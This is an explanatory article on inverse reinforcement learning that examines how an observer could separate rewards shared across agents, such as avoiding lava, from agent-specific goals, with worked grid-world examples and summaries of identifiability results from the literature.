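# Separating shared rewards from agent-specific rewards when inferring another agent's objective

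## The problem and the terms it needs

An agent, called the *observer*, can try to infer what another agent wants by watching it act. The observer might be a robot that shares a room with people, or a person watching a stranger. Some of the other agent's motives probably match the observer's own, since most agents avoid injury, but others are specific to that agent. An observer that could tell the two kinds apart could apply what it knows about the shared motives to agents it has never met, and focus on learning what is particular to each one. Research on this idea comes from machine learning, robotics and psychology.

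Suppose two agents move around a grid. Some squares hold lava, and either agent loses 10 points when it steps on one. The grid also holds green pellets, worth 1 point to the first agent only, and red pellets, worth 1 point to the second agent only. The observer sees both agents move but never sees their points. Both agents avoid the lava, so the observer has evidence from two agents that lava is bad, but from only one that a given colour is good.

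Published experiments use similar grids. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid where each agent collects pellets of its own colour. *Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Kyi and colleagues, 2026) uses an 8 × 8 world where one agent looks for wood, one for stone and one for diamond, and all three lose reward in lava.

### Rewards, values and behaviour

A *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means where the agent is and which pellets are left. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to make the long-run total of these numbers large. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state make up a *Markov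 decision process*, the standard model in this field.

Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total that the agent cares about is

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. With γ = 0.9, a pellet that the agent picks up on its third move adds 0.81 to the total instead of 1. The *value function* V(s) is the total that an agent expects from state s onwards under some policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

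Reward and value can easily differ. An empty square beside a green pellet has a reward of zero, but its value to the first agent is high because the pellet is one step away. Values therefore depend on both what an agent wants and the layout of its surroundings. Moving the pellet changes the values but not the reward function.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. It learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an agent pursuing its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert drivers. In each case, the data include situations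 and choices but not rewards.

Inferring an agent's reward function can be more useful to an observer than copying its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, argued that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this point. In the grid, the first agent's policy is a long table of moves that fits one map. Its reward function consists of two facts, about lava and about green pellets, which still hold on a map with the lava somewhere else.

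An agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same best policy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. No demonstration can rule this reward out if the observer assumes only that the agent acts optimally.

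Many IRL methods instead assume that an agent chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so that actions with higher Q-values are more likely. An agent with zero reward everywhere would then move at random, so steady movement towards green pellets would be evidence that its reward is not zero everywhere. Other ambiguities remain, such as Senadeera and colleagues' example of an agent that moves from point A to point B and might be either attracted to B or repelled by A.

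*Potential shaping* is a systematic source of such ambiguity. It assigns any number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for every step from state s to s′. Roughly speaking, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering, so its best behaviour does not change. An observer who sees only that behaviour cannot tell the altered reward from the original. Researchers therefore ask whether a reward is *identifiable*, meaning that the data determine it, given the stated assumptions, up to differences that do not matter. Which differences matter depends on how the observer will use the reward, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another.

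### Splitting the reward in two

Write the reward function of agent i as

R_i = G + S_i

where G is the *shared reward*, the part that the agents have in common, and S_i is the *agent-specific reward*, the part that belongs to agent i's own goal. In the grid, G is −10 on lava and 0 elsewhere. S₁ is 1 for a green pellet, S₂ is 1 for a red one, and both are 0 otherwise.

"Shared" here means that the same reward rule applies to each agent from its own position, not that the agents receive a joint payout. When the first agent steps in lava, the second loses nothing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) build the main experiments in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* on this condition. Each agent's observation is centred on itself, so one reward function covers all the agents. They also explain that if the agents' reward functions differ and agent i applies its own to agent j's experience, the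 result is the reward that i would have received in j's place, which may be far from what j received.

The equation does not determine the split, because adding any function to G and subtracting it from every S_i leaves all the totals unchanged. Chang and colleagues point this out for a constant, which matters when someone trains a new agent on G alone. Adding a positive constant rewards that agent for every extra step it survives, while adding a negative one gives it a reason to end the episode early, perhaps by walking into the lava. They therefore rescale their estimate of G to lie between −1 and 1. They also add a training term that pushes G to account for most of the total, to rule out a solution in which G is zero and each S_i carries the whole reward. This choice is reasonable, but a different rule would split the total differently.

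"Shared" is therefore relative to a group. If the observer had met only agents that like green pellets, it couldn't tell from their rewards that this preference was agent-specific, and it would include green in G along with the lava.

A shared reward is also broader than a *constraint*, a limit on behaviour that holds whatever the task, such as never breaking a plate. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, treat a hard constraint as a reward of minus infinity for whatever it forbids and zero for everything else. Their example is a household robot that should handle delicate objects with care, close cupboard doors and save electricity while it does its chores. Saving electricity calls for a small negative reward rather than a ban, because the robot should use as little as it can but still has to use some.

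Given this split, we can ask whether the observer can find G, whether it can find S_i, and whether knowing G improves its estimate of S_i. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one well does little to answer the others.

An observer who has watched only the first agent, on one map, cannot tell whether its lava avoidance and its taste for green are shared or specific to it. Finding G therefore requires variation, which other agents or other tasks can provide. Existing methods often also start with part of the answer. Glazer and colleagues assume that the learner already knows each task-specific reward and needs only the shared remainder. Chang and colleagues assume that it has each agent's total reward, either from the simulator or from an earlier round of IRL, and needs only to divide it. An observer who sees only behaviour starts with neither kind of reward information.

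An observer that knew both R_i and G exactly could find S_i by subtracting G from R_i. In practice, it has only an estimate of R_i, with all the ambiguities described above, and any error in G produces an equal and opposite error in S_i.

G *helps* if an observer who is told G estimates S_i more accurately than one who sees the same demonstrations without it. Suppose the second agent takes a long way round some lava, crosses a blue tile and reaches a red pellet. An observer that knows about lava can attribute the detour to it, while one that does not may decide that the agent likes blue tiles. But a borrowed G can also make the estimate much worse. Suppose the agent is fireproof and a lava square blocks the only route to the pellet. An observer that wrongly believes lava takes 10 points from every agent will see the agent walk through and conclude that a red pellet is worth more than 10,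 when it is worth 1.

### The 2019 statement of the problem

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) raised the issue in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* while working on a different problem, how to keep a learning agent from harming others as it pursues its own goal. Their algorithm, Empathic DQN, has the agent imagine trading places with another agent and judge the result by its own values. The observer's own reward or value function serves as a *template*, a first model of the observed agent's. For instance, a robot that has learned that falls are dangerous to itself can guess that they are dangerous to most other agents with bodies.

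The guess works for falls but fails for many other things. For example, a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat will not. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method sidesteps the question of which types of reward to project onto which types of agent. They note that many agents may suffer similar physical harms, while many rewards are specific to an agent or a task. In their discussion, they write that gross physical stress may be bad for a wide class of agents, but two people may disagree about whether a certain food is disgusting or delicious, and an agent should extend rewards of that second kind to others only narrowly.

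They suggest a few approaches but don't test them. One is to give the agent more than a single number by labeling each reward as belonging to the task or corresponding to physical harm. Another is for the agent to learn to factor its rewards by itself. To complement both, they suggest that the agent could learn from cases where its empathy fails, for example when the other agent signals that it has just incurred a large negative reward.

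These proposals differ in what they require. Labels would give the observer a candidate for G without any inference from other agents' behaviour, but someone must still decide which labels carry over to whom. Factoring would need data in which the parts vary separately. Feedback could correct mistakes of either kind, but only after the harm has occurred, and only agents able to send the signal could provide it. All of these proposals start from the observer's own reward, so the G they aim at is whatever the observer has in common with others. Chang and colleagues' G instead comes from a population that need not include the observer.

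Bussmann and colleagues also mention in passing that their method could be combined with IRL and serve as a prior when an agent meets a new kind of agent. That remark comes closest to the question of whether the shared rewards improve the estimate of the agent-specific ones. They do not say how the prior should treat rewards that are not shared. Senadeera and colleagues later called the assumption of identical values an obvious limitation.

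Parts of the problem predate the 2019 paper. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) used prior distributions to express how closely different experts or tasks are related, so that an observer could learn from all of them together and still tell their goals apart. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) assumed that a person has an "inherent" reward that gives each state a baseline in all of that person's tasks. The 2019 paper added the idea that the observer could look for the shared part of the reward in its own experience.

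### Why "intrinsic" is a poor name for the shared part

Several authors call one half of the split "intrinsic", and they do not mean the same half.

In the oldest of these usages, "intrinsic" refers to curiosity and similar drives. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) took the term from psychology, where behaviour is intrinsically motivated if the agent engages in it for its own sake and not as a step towards solving a practical problem. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word in the same way. Extrinsic reward concerns the task, intrinsic reward encourages things like exploration, and a common method is to add the two with weights. Avoiding injury is extrinsic in this sense. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, lists pain avoidance next to food as a typical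 extrinsic outcome. The lava penalty, the clearest example of a shared reward, is therefore extrinsic too. However, *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* (Barto, Singh and Lewis) concludes that no hard and fast feature separates the two kinds of reward signal and that they lie along a continuum.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses "intrinsic" differently, to mean whatever stays constant across one person's tasks. In its example, a person gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues during a working day. Each task has its own goal, but the person cares about health, money, and moral and legal principles in all of them. The total reward is Y = θ⋆ + R, where θ⋆ is the intrinsic part and R is the reward for the task. Harm avoidance therefore counts as intrinsic in this usage. A self-driving car rewarded only for parallel parking might box in the neighbouring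 cars, because R leaves out the courtesy that θ⋆ contains.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word for what an agent wants before it takes anyone else's welfare into account. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (the sum of the other agents' r_k)

where r_i is its intrinsic reward and λ_i its level of altruism. At λ_i = 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it weighs their average welfare equally with its own, and at −1 it values harm to them as much as its own good. The first agent's r_i would include both the lava and the green pellets, so it spans G and S_i together. To confuse matters further, Mohamed and colleagues describe concern for others as itself an intrinsic reward when a designer builds it into a learning agent, which puts it on the opposite side of the line.

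The word "task" can be misleading in the same way. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), all the demonstrators do the same job in different styles, so the task reward is the part they share.

| Work | Name for G | Name for S_i | What i counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | general reward | specific reward | agents |
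| Glazer and colleagues | common-sense reward | task-specific reward | tasks |
| Amin and colleagues | intrinsic reward | task reward | one person's tasks |
| *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference* | task reward | strategy reward | demonstrators |

"Shared" and "agent-specific" avoid these clashes, but the distinction in the last column still matters. The algebra is the same whether i counts agents or tasks, but the evidence is different. A vegetarian avoids meat at breakfast, at work and at a wedding, so an observer who follows only this person through many tasks will find a reward common to all of them and may wrongly expect the next person to have it too.

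## What theory says about recovering the split

An observer who wants to split R_i into G + S_i faces two ambiguities. Behaviour does not fully determine the total R_i, and even an exactly known R_i does not determine G and S_i. Watching the same agents on the same map for longer does not resolve either ambiguity.

### From behaviour to a total reward

Suppose an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), as many IRL methods assume. For such an agent, potential shaping is the only ambiguity. Kang sets out the theorem, crediting it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). In a known environment with a known discount factor, two reward functions R and R′ produce the same choice probabilities if and only if some function φ on the states satisfies

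R′(s, a) − R(s, a) = γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

for every state s and action a, where E[φ(s′)] is the average of φ over the states that may come next. The "if" half is easy to check. Shaping lowers every Q-value in state s by the same number, φ(s). The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so φ(s) cancels.

For example, take an agent that moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay where it is or go to the other room, and γ is 0.9. Its reward is 1 for each step that it begins in B and 0 for each step that it begins in A. Two choices of φ turn this into quite different rewards:

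| Step | Original reward | φ(A) = 0, φ(B) = 10 | φ(A) = φ(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 1 | −9 | 0 |

Under the original reward, B is pleasant. With φ = 10 only in B, the agent gains by entering B, loses by leaving it and gets nothing for staying there. With φ = 10 in both rooms, B is neutral and A is unpleasant. An optimal agent behaves the same way in all three cases because, whichever room it starts a step in, it is 0.9 better off ending the step in B than in A. If A were harmful to everyone and B were one agent's private goal, the observer could not tell from that agent's movements whether it was avoiding harm or pursuing its goal.

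The three rewards no longer imply the same behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the door of room B jams, so that both actions in B leave the agent there. Under the original reward, the agent should be indifferent to trying the door. An observer who had inferred the reward with φ(B) = 10 alone would expect the agent to avoid trying it, since that action still carries a penalty of 9.

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the room and not on the action, φ must be the same in A and B, because otherwise the added term would differ between staying and going. The only remaining ambiguity is between "B is pleasant" and "A is unpleasant", which differ by a constant. Kang explains that whether the assumption removes this much ambiguity depends on how actions move the agent between states.

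Economists usually assume instead that the reward of one action in each state is known. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalises this to fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Such a rule selects one reward function from those that fit the observed behaviour, but it is a convention, so it cannot show whether room A actually hurts.

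Van der Laan and colleagues also point out that the set always includes log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes each action. This reward is higher for actions the agent takes more often, and it has no terms for lava or pellets. An observer can still use it to compare policies without knowing the true reward, because shaping changes the expected totals of any two policies by the same amount if they start from the same states. But the observer cannot use it to separate the shared part of the reward from the agent-specific part.

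The size of the reward is ambiguous too. A *temperature* λ represents how consistently an agent chooses the better action, with choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) note in *TRAIL-IRL* that multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves behaviour unchanged. The observer may therefore learn that lava is ten times as bad as a green pellet is good, but not whether the values are −10 and 1 or −20 and 2. To split the reward by subtracting its own G from an estimate of R_i, the observer needs both in the same units.

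More demonstrations help an observer learn only the parts of a reward that affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations make the error about ten times smaller. However, they weight this error by how strongly each combination of weights affects the fit to behaviour. The measure therefore leaves out any combination that has no effect on behaviour, and more demonstrations may not reduce the observer's error about it.

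### From total rewards to their parts

Even if the observer knows R₁ and R₂ exactly, more than one split fits them. On a green pellet, R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0. The natural reading is that G is 0 and the first agent has a private taste for green. But G could also be 1, meaning green is good for everyone, if the second agent has a private dislike of −1 that cancels it. On lava, where both totals are −10, G might be −10, or G might be 0 and each agent might have its own private aversion.

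Adding any function h to the shared reward G and subtracting it from the agent-specific rewards S₁ and S₂ leaves each agent's total reward unchanged. The agents act only on their totals, so an observer cannot distinguish these splits from behaviour on any map. To choose one, the observer needs a rule about what counts as shared.

One natural rule is to go with the majority. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity*, work out when this succeeds. They study time series, such as revenue records from many shops, rather than rewards. Each shop i has a matrix of coefficients A_i that predicts its next figures from its current ones, and they write A_i = G + S_i, where G is common to all the shops. This split has the same algebra and the same ambiguity as the split for rewards.

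The split is provably unique if, at every entry of the matrix, fewer than half of the shops deviate from G. Suppose G and some other G̃ both satisfied this condition. At any given entry, more than half of the shops would match G and more than half would match G̃. These majorities must overlap, so at least one shop would match both, and G and G̃ must be equal at that entry.

The condition cannot separate the rewards of two agents. It requires that fewer than half of the agents deviate from the shared reward, so with two agents, neither can deviate. Their rewards must then be identical everywhere, which leaves nothing to split. Fan and colleagues show that the threshold cannot be loosened, because once half of the agents may deviate, different shared rewards can fit the same total rewards.

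Adding a third agent changes this. If it collects blue pellets, then for each colour, two of the three agents are indifferent to it, so G is 0 on every pellet and −10 on lava. If it collects green pellets, the majority rule puts green into G and assigns the agent that collects red a private dislike of green. The rule then describes what is typical of the group, which may not be what the observer wanted to know.

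A large and varied population makes G easier to estimate as well as identifiable. When the observer has to estimate everything from limited data, errors in the agent-specific parts carry over into the estimate of G. Fan and colleagues bound this carried-over error, which shrinks as m/N falls, where N is the size of the group and m is the largest number of members that deviate at any one entry. With 100 agents, m/N is 0.05 if at most five deviate at each entry and 0.4 if 40 do.

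This rule is hard to apply to rewards because it compares totals entry by entry, and behaviour determines each total only up to shaping. For two agents with exactly the same motives, an observer could recover "B is pleasant" for one and "A is unpleasant" for the other, and the recovered totals would seem to disagree at every entry.

Putting all the rewards into a common form first would fix that, but it may leave no majority to use. Zhu and colleagues, for example, require the rewards of the actions in each state to average zero. In that form, a reward for one pellet becomes a reward for each move towards it, across much of the map, so agents with different goals would differ almost everywhere. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state avoids this problem, where that assumption is reasonable.

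*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, which counts a feature as shared if everyone's reward depends on it. The paper studies people who rate text for training language models. In its illustration, one rater's scores depend on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, so features 3 and 4 are shared. The paper proves that an observer can recover the shared features, up to a reversible re-coding, if each rater's score is a weighted sum of features and the weights vary enough between raters.

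This rule does give an answer for two agents on the grid. Lava affects both rewards and each colour affects only one, so lava is shared and the colours are not. However, the rule identifies what the agents share, but not how much. If lava reduces one agent's reward by 10 points and the other's by 4, the shared penalty could be 4, 7 or 10.

Ng and colleagues' observer also starts with the scores, which an observer of behaviour would have to infer. If all the raters happened to favour long answers, length would look like part of what makes an answer good. The training term that Chang and colleagues use to make G account for most of the total is another rule of this kind.

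### What a known shared part can add

Suppose now that the observer already knows G, perhaps from its own experience, and wants to infer S_i. Let F be the set of total rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. The candidates for S_i are then the functions R − G, one for each R in F, so subtracting G leaves as many candidates as there were total rewards.

In the two-room example, let G be −1 for each step that begins in A, because A is cold and everyone dislikes cold. Subtracting G from the three rewards in the table leaves three candidates for the agent-specific part. One is 1 everywhere, one is 0 everywhere, and the third mixes gains and losses for moving between rooms. These candidates differ from each other by shaping, just as the totals did.

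The observer has still learned something, because all three candidates are shaped versions of zero. If G is right, the cold explains everything the agent does, and there is no sign of a private goal. But the observer had to assume G. The same behaviour also fits a G of zero combined with a private liking for B, so the observer could not tell from the data if G were wrong.

For G to narrow down the possibilities, the observer has to assume something more about S_i. It might know that the agent has one of a few possible goals. It can then add G to each candidate S, work out how an agent with that total would behave, and apply Bayes' rule to the demonstration D:

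P(S | D, G) ∝ P(S) × P(D | G + S)

In the earlier example of the detour across a blue tile, suppose the observer knows that the agent wants either the tile or the red pellet. If the observer accounts for the lava penalty, they would expect an agent that wants the pellet to take the whole route, including the detour. If they ignore the penalty, they would expect that agent to go straight, so they would treat the detour as evidence that it wants the tile. How much accounting for the penalty helps depends on the map and on whether G is right.

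One could also assume that S_i assigns no reward to harm-related features and G assigns none to any others. This removes the ambiguity in the additive split, because h must be zero on harm-related features, or S_i would assign reward to them, and zero on all other features, or G would assign reward to those.

Under the same assumption, knowing G fixes the scale. Suppose IRL, with the temperature set to 1, gives −5 for lava and 0.5 for a green pellet. If the observer knows that lava is worth −10, it can double both numbers and conclude that the pellet is worth 1 and the agent's temperature is 2.

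An error in the unit distorts every estimate. If the agent minds lava only half as much as the observer thinks, the observer will overestimate the value of all the agent's goals by a factor of two. The assumption also fails for an agent whose goal involves the harm itself, such as a firefighter who runs towards a fire. The observer would attribute the firefighter's behaviour to a very large reward for whatever lies behind the flames.

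### Repeated IRL

Amin and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the shared part of a reward to any accuracy, in a setting where it already knows the other part. The total reward is Y = θ⋆ + R, where θ⋆ is the part that one person brings to every task and R is the task reward. The observer knows R, how each task's environment works, and that θ⋆ lies between −1 and 1 in every state. Each demonstration shows how much time the person's best policy spends in each state, which is more informative than a single recorded route.

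Changing the task removes nearly all of the shaping ambiguity. Amin and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state, and show that two candidates θ and θ′ lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Their proof constructs a task that separates any other pair. It sets R = −θ′, so a person with θ′ always has a total reward of zero. A person with θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. The person starts in i and chooses between staying there and moving to j for good. Someone with θ will always move, while someone with θ′ is just as happy to stay. The remaining constant doesn't affect any choice, and the paper removes it by setting θ⋆ to zero in one reference state.

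If the observer can choose the tasks, it can find θ⋆ by binary search. Imagine a draughty room next to a corridor, with the corridor as the reference state. The person starts in the room and either stays there forever or leaves for the corridor forever. The observer decides how much the task pays for being in the room. The person stays if θ⋆ + R is above zero, so each choice shows whether θ⋆ is above or below −R. If the true value of θ⋆ in the room is −0.3, the search goes like this:

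| Task | Payment R | θ⋆ + R | Choice | What the observer knows about θ⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | leave | between −1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | stay | between −0.5 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | leave | between −0.5 and −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.075 | stay | between −0.375 and −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 | stay | between −0.3125 and −0.25 |

Each task halves the interval. After k tasks, the midpoint is within 1/2ᵏ of the truth, so seven tasks are enough for an error of at most 0.01 and ten for an error of at most 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε grows no faster than a multiple of log(1/ε), written O(log(1/ε)).

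This number does not depend on how many states there are. The person may start in any state, and the demonstration reveals the person's choice in each one, so the observer can run a separate search for every state at the same time. Amin and colleagues add that a similar proof works without task rewards if the observer can vary the environment instead.

This speed depends on the person never making a mistake. If the person in the example had accidentally stayed in the first task, the observer would have discarded every negative value of θ⋆, and no later task would restore them. The observer must also be able to set any payment, which is realistic in a laboratory but not for a robot in someone's kitchen.

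Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that the observer does not choose. The observer now acts on the person's behalf. If its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates what to do. The observer keeps track of the possible values of θ⋆ with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of unknown values. The algorithm repeats these steps:

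1. The observer acts as if θ⋆ were at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If it makes a mistake, the person's demonstration must be better than the observer's policy under the true θ⋆, although it looked no better from the centre. The true θ⋆ therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre.
3. The observer discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The algorithm always keeps a small region close to θ⋆, so the volume cannot fall below that region's volume. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)).

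They also prove that for any algorithm, some sequence of tasks causes a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). Each task in the proof tests one value at the middle of its remaining possible range, so the observer can only guess and is wrong about half the time.

The two bounds are far apart. With ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, the upper bound allows about 1,065 mistakes, while the proof of the lower bound guarantees an average of only about five. If the person demonstrates single routes instead of complete policies, the upper bound is worse, growing roughly with d²/ε².

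An observer can make few mistakes without having found θ⋆. If the same task comes up every day, the observer can copy the first demonstration, never make another mistake and learn nothing more about what the person cares about. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause the algorithm to make a further mistake, the centre of its ellipsoid is within ε of θ⋆. But an observer who does not choose the tasks cannot ensure that this condition is met.

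These proofs concern one person across many tasks. The observer knows the task reward and looks for the part that the tasks have in common. In contrast, an observer who meets a stranger may know something about the shared part but does not know the goal. The proofs also do not show that different people have the same θ⋆.

However, the shared reward G can help reveal the agent-specific reward S_i if G can vary while S_i stays fixed. Suppose each patch of thorns takes 0.25 points from any agent that crosses it, and an observer places a pellet behind different numbers of patches. Ignoring discounting, an agent that crosses three patches but refuses to cross five must value the pellet at between 0.75 and 1.25 points. The observer has to know G, control the map and see the same agent choose several times.

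### Avoiding harm as a means to an end

Harm avoidance may not be part of the reward at all, which is an objection to the whole approach. An agent that only wants pellets has a good reason to avoid lava if lava would destroy it. Suppose such an agent can collect one pellet on each of its next three moves, with γ = 0.9. These are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to it, so it treats lava as if it carried a penalty of 2.71, even though its reward function contains none. An observer who sees it walk round the lava might wrongly add a lava penalty to G.

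The two explanations predict different behavior when the agent has less to lose. With one pellet left, an agent that only wants pellets would risk the lava for any prize above 1. With none left, it would not mind the lava at all. An agent with a lava penalty of 10 in its reward would still demand a prize of more than 10 in either case. It is therefore most useful to observe agents that have finished their tasks, or that face an injury that hurts but does not interfere with their tasks. An agent that still avoids the injury in these cases probably has the penalty in its reward.

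*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a similar example about poker. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, given the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could tell which motive she had by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand. They add that we already make many assumptions when we read other people this way.

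A partial reply to the objection is that harm avoidance can be shared even if it is only a means to an end. Almost any agent with a goal does worse if it is destroyed, so the observer could treat harm avoidance as a shared part of the value function without changing the reward function. This should predict behaviour well as long as injury has the same consequences for every agent. It would fail for a robot that can restore itself from a backup, which would lose little by walking into the lava.

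In principle, an observer could also separate the two cases without seeing the agent in a new situation. An agent with the penalty in its reward would step into lava by accident less often than its remaining pellets alone would explain. But this inference depends on knowing how well the agent turns its rewards into actions. A person who overestimates the danger of lava and a person who particularly hates it may behave identically.

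### Reward and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this last difficulty is completely general. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, the process that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour does not rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner.

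Consider an agent that walks round the lava to a green pellet. The obvious explanation is that it likes green, dislikes lava and plans sensibly. But the same behaviour fits several other pairs:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this route whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that it in fact takes, and its planner looks only one step ahead.
- The agent likes lava and dislikes green, and its planner always picks the worst option.

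Observing the agent on more maps does not help, because each of these pairs can also account for everything it does there. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping, since a sufficient variety of tasks removes most of the ambiguity from shaping. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy the observer adopts on the agent's behalf, there is some reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

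Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward. A program for the agent who wants nothing needs little more than a description of the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original.

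They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with arguments but don't prove it. The result about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture.

They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot learn from observation. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

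One such assumption is that the other agent is like the observer. If the observer assumes that lava is bad for the other agent too, it can reject the explanations in which the agent likes lava or wants nothing. The agent's route round the lava then becomes evidence about its planner, since it shows that the agent tends to avoid what it dislikes. If the same planner also handles pellets, the agent probably approaches what it likes, so it likes green. A known shared reward can therefore help the observer judge how rational an agent is, as well as what it wants.

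A more common choice is to restrict the planner. Zhu and colleagues assume that agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ is positive but can differ between agents. This rules out agents that systematically pick the worst option. Zhu and colleagues also fix the average and size of each reward function. If the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, and every state is reachable from every other, long enough records of movement then determine both the rewards and the temperatures.

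The version of the method that best fit 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks had four types of reward and three levels of randomness. This suggests that the birds differed both in their aims and in how directly they pursued them.

This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because a temperature describes random errors and many human errors are systematic. Adding noise to the model does not help explain someone who always underestimates how long a journey will take. The assumption that "the other agent is like me" has a similar gap. An agent that avoids lava competently may not plan as well about other things, just as a person can be careful around fire and bad with money. The observer still has to assume that the agent pursues its private goals about as rationally as it avoids the harms that everyone shares.

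## How a known shared part changes an inference

If the observer assumes that an agent pursues its private goals about as rationally as it avoids harm, the observer can use Bayes' rule to work out what knowing G adds to the inference.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Many IRL methods return one reward function, even though several usually fit the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every candidate a probability. Their observer starts with a *prior* P(R), its probability for each reward function before it sees the agent act. After a demonstration D, it calculates the *posterior*

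P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Πₜ [ exp(α Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(α Q*(sₜ, a)) ]

where Q* is the Q-function of the best policy under R, Π multiplies over the observed steps and Σ adds over the actions available at each step. The fraction in brackets is the exponential choice rule described earlier, known as *softmax*, and α is 1 divided by the temperature.

An observer can include outside knowledge in its prior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir did this for simulated dungeon games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. A prior that included this relationship gave more accurate reward estimates than priors that treated each state separately. Knowledge of a shared reward G can be included in the same way. An observer that is certain of G considers only reward functions of the form G + S, while a less certain observer also gives some probability to others.

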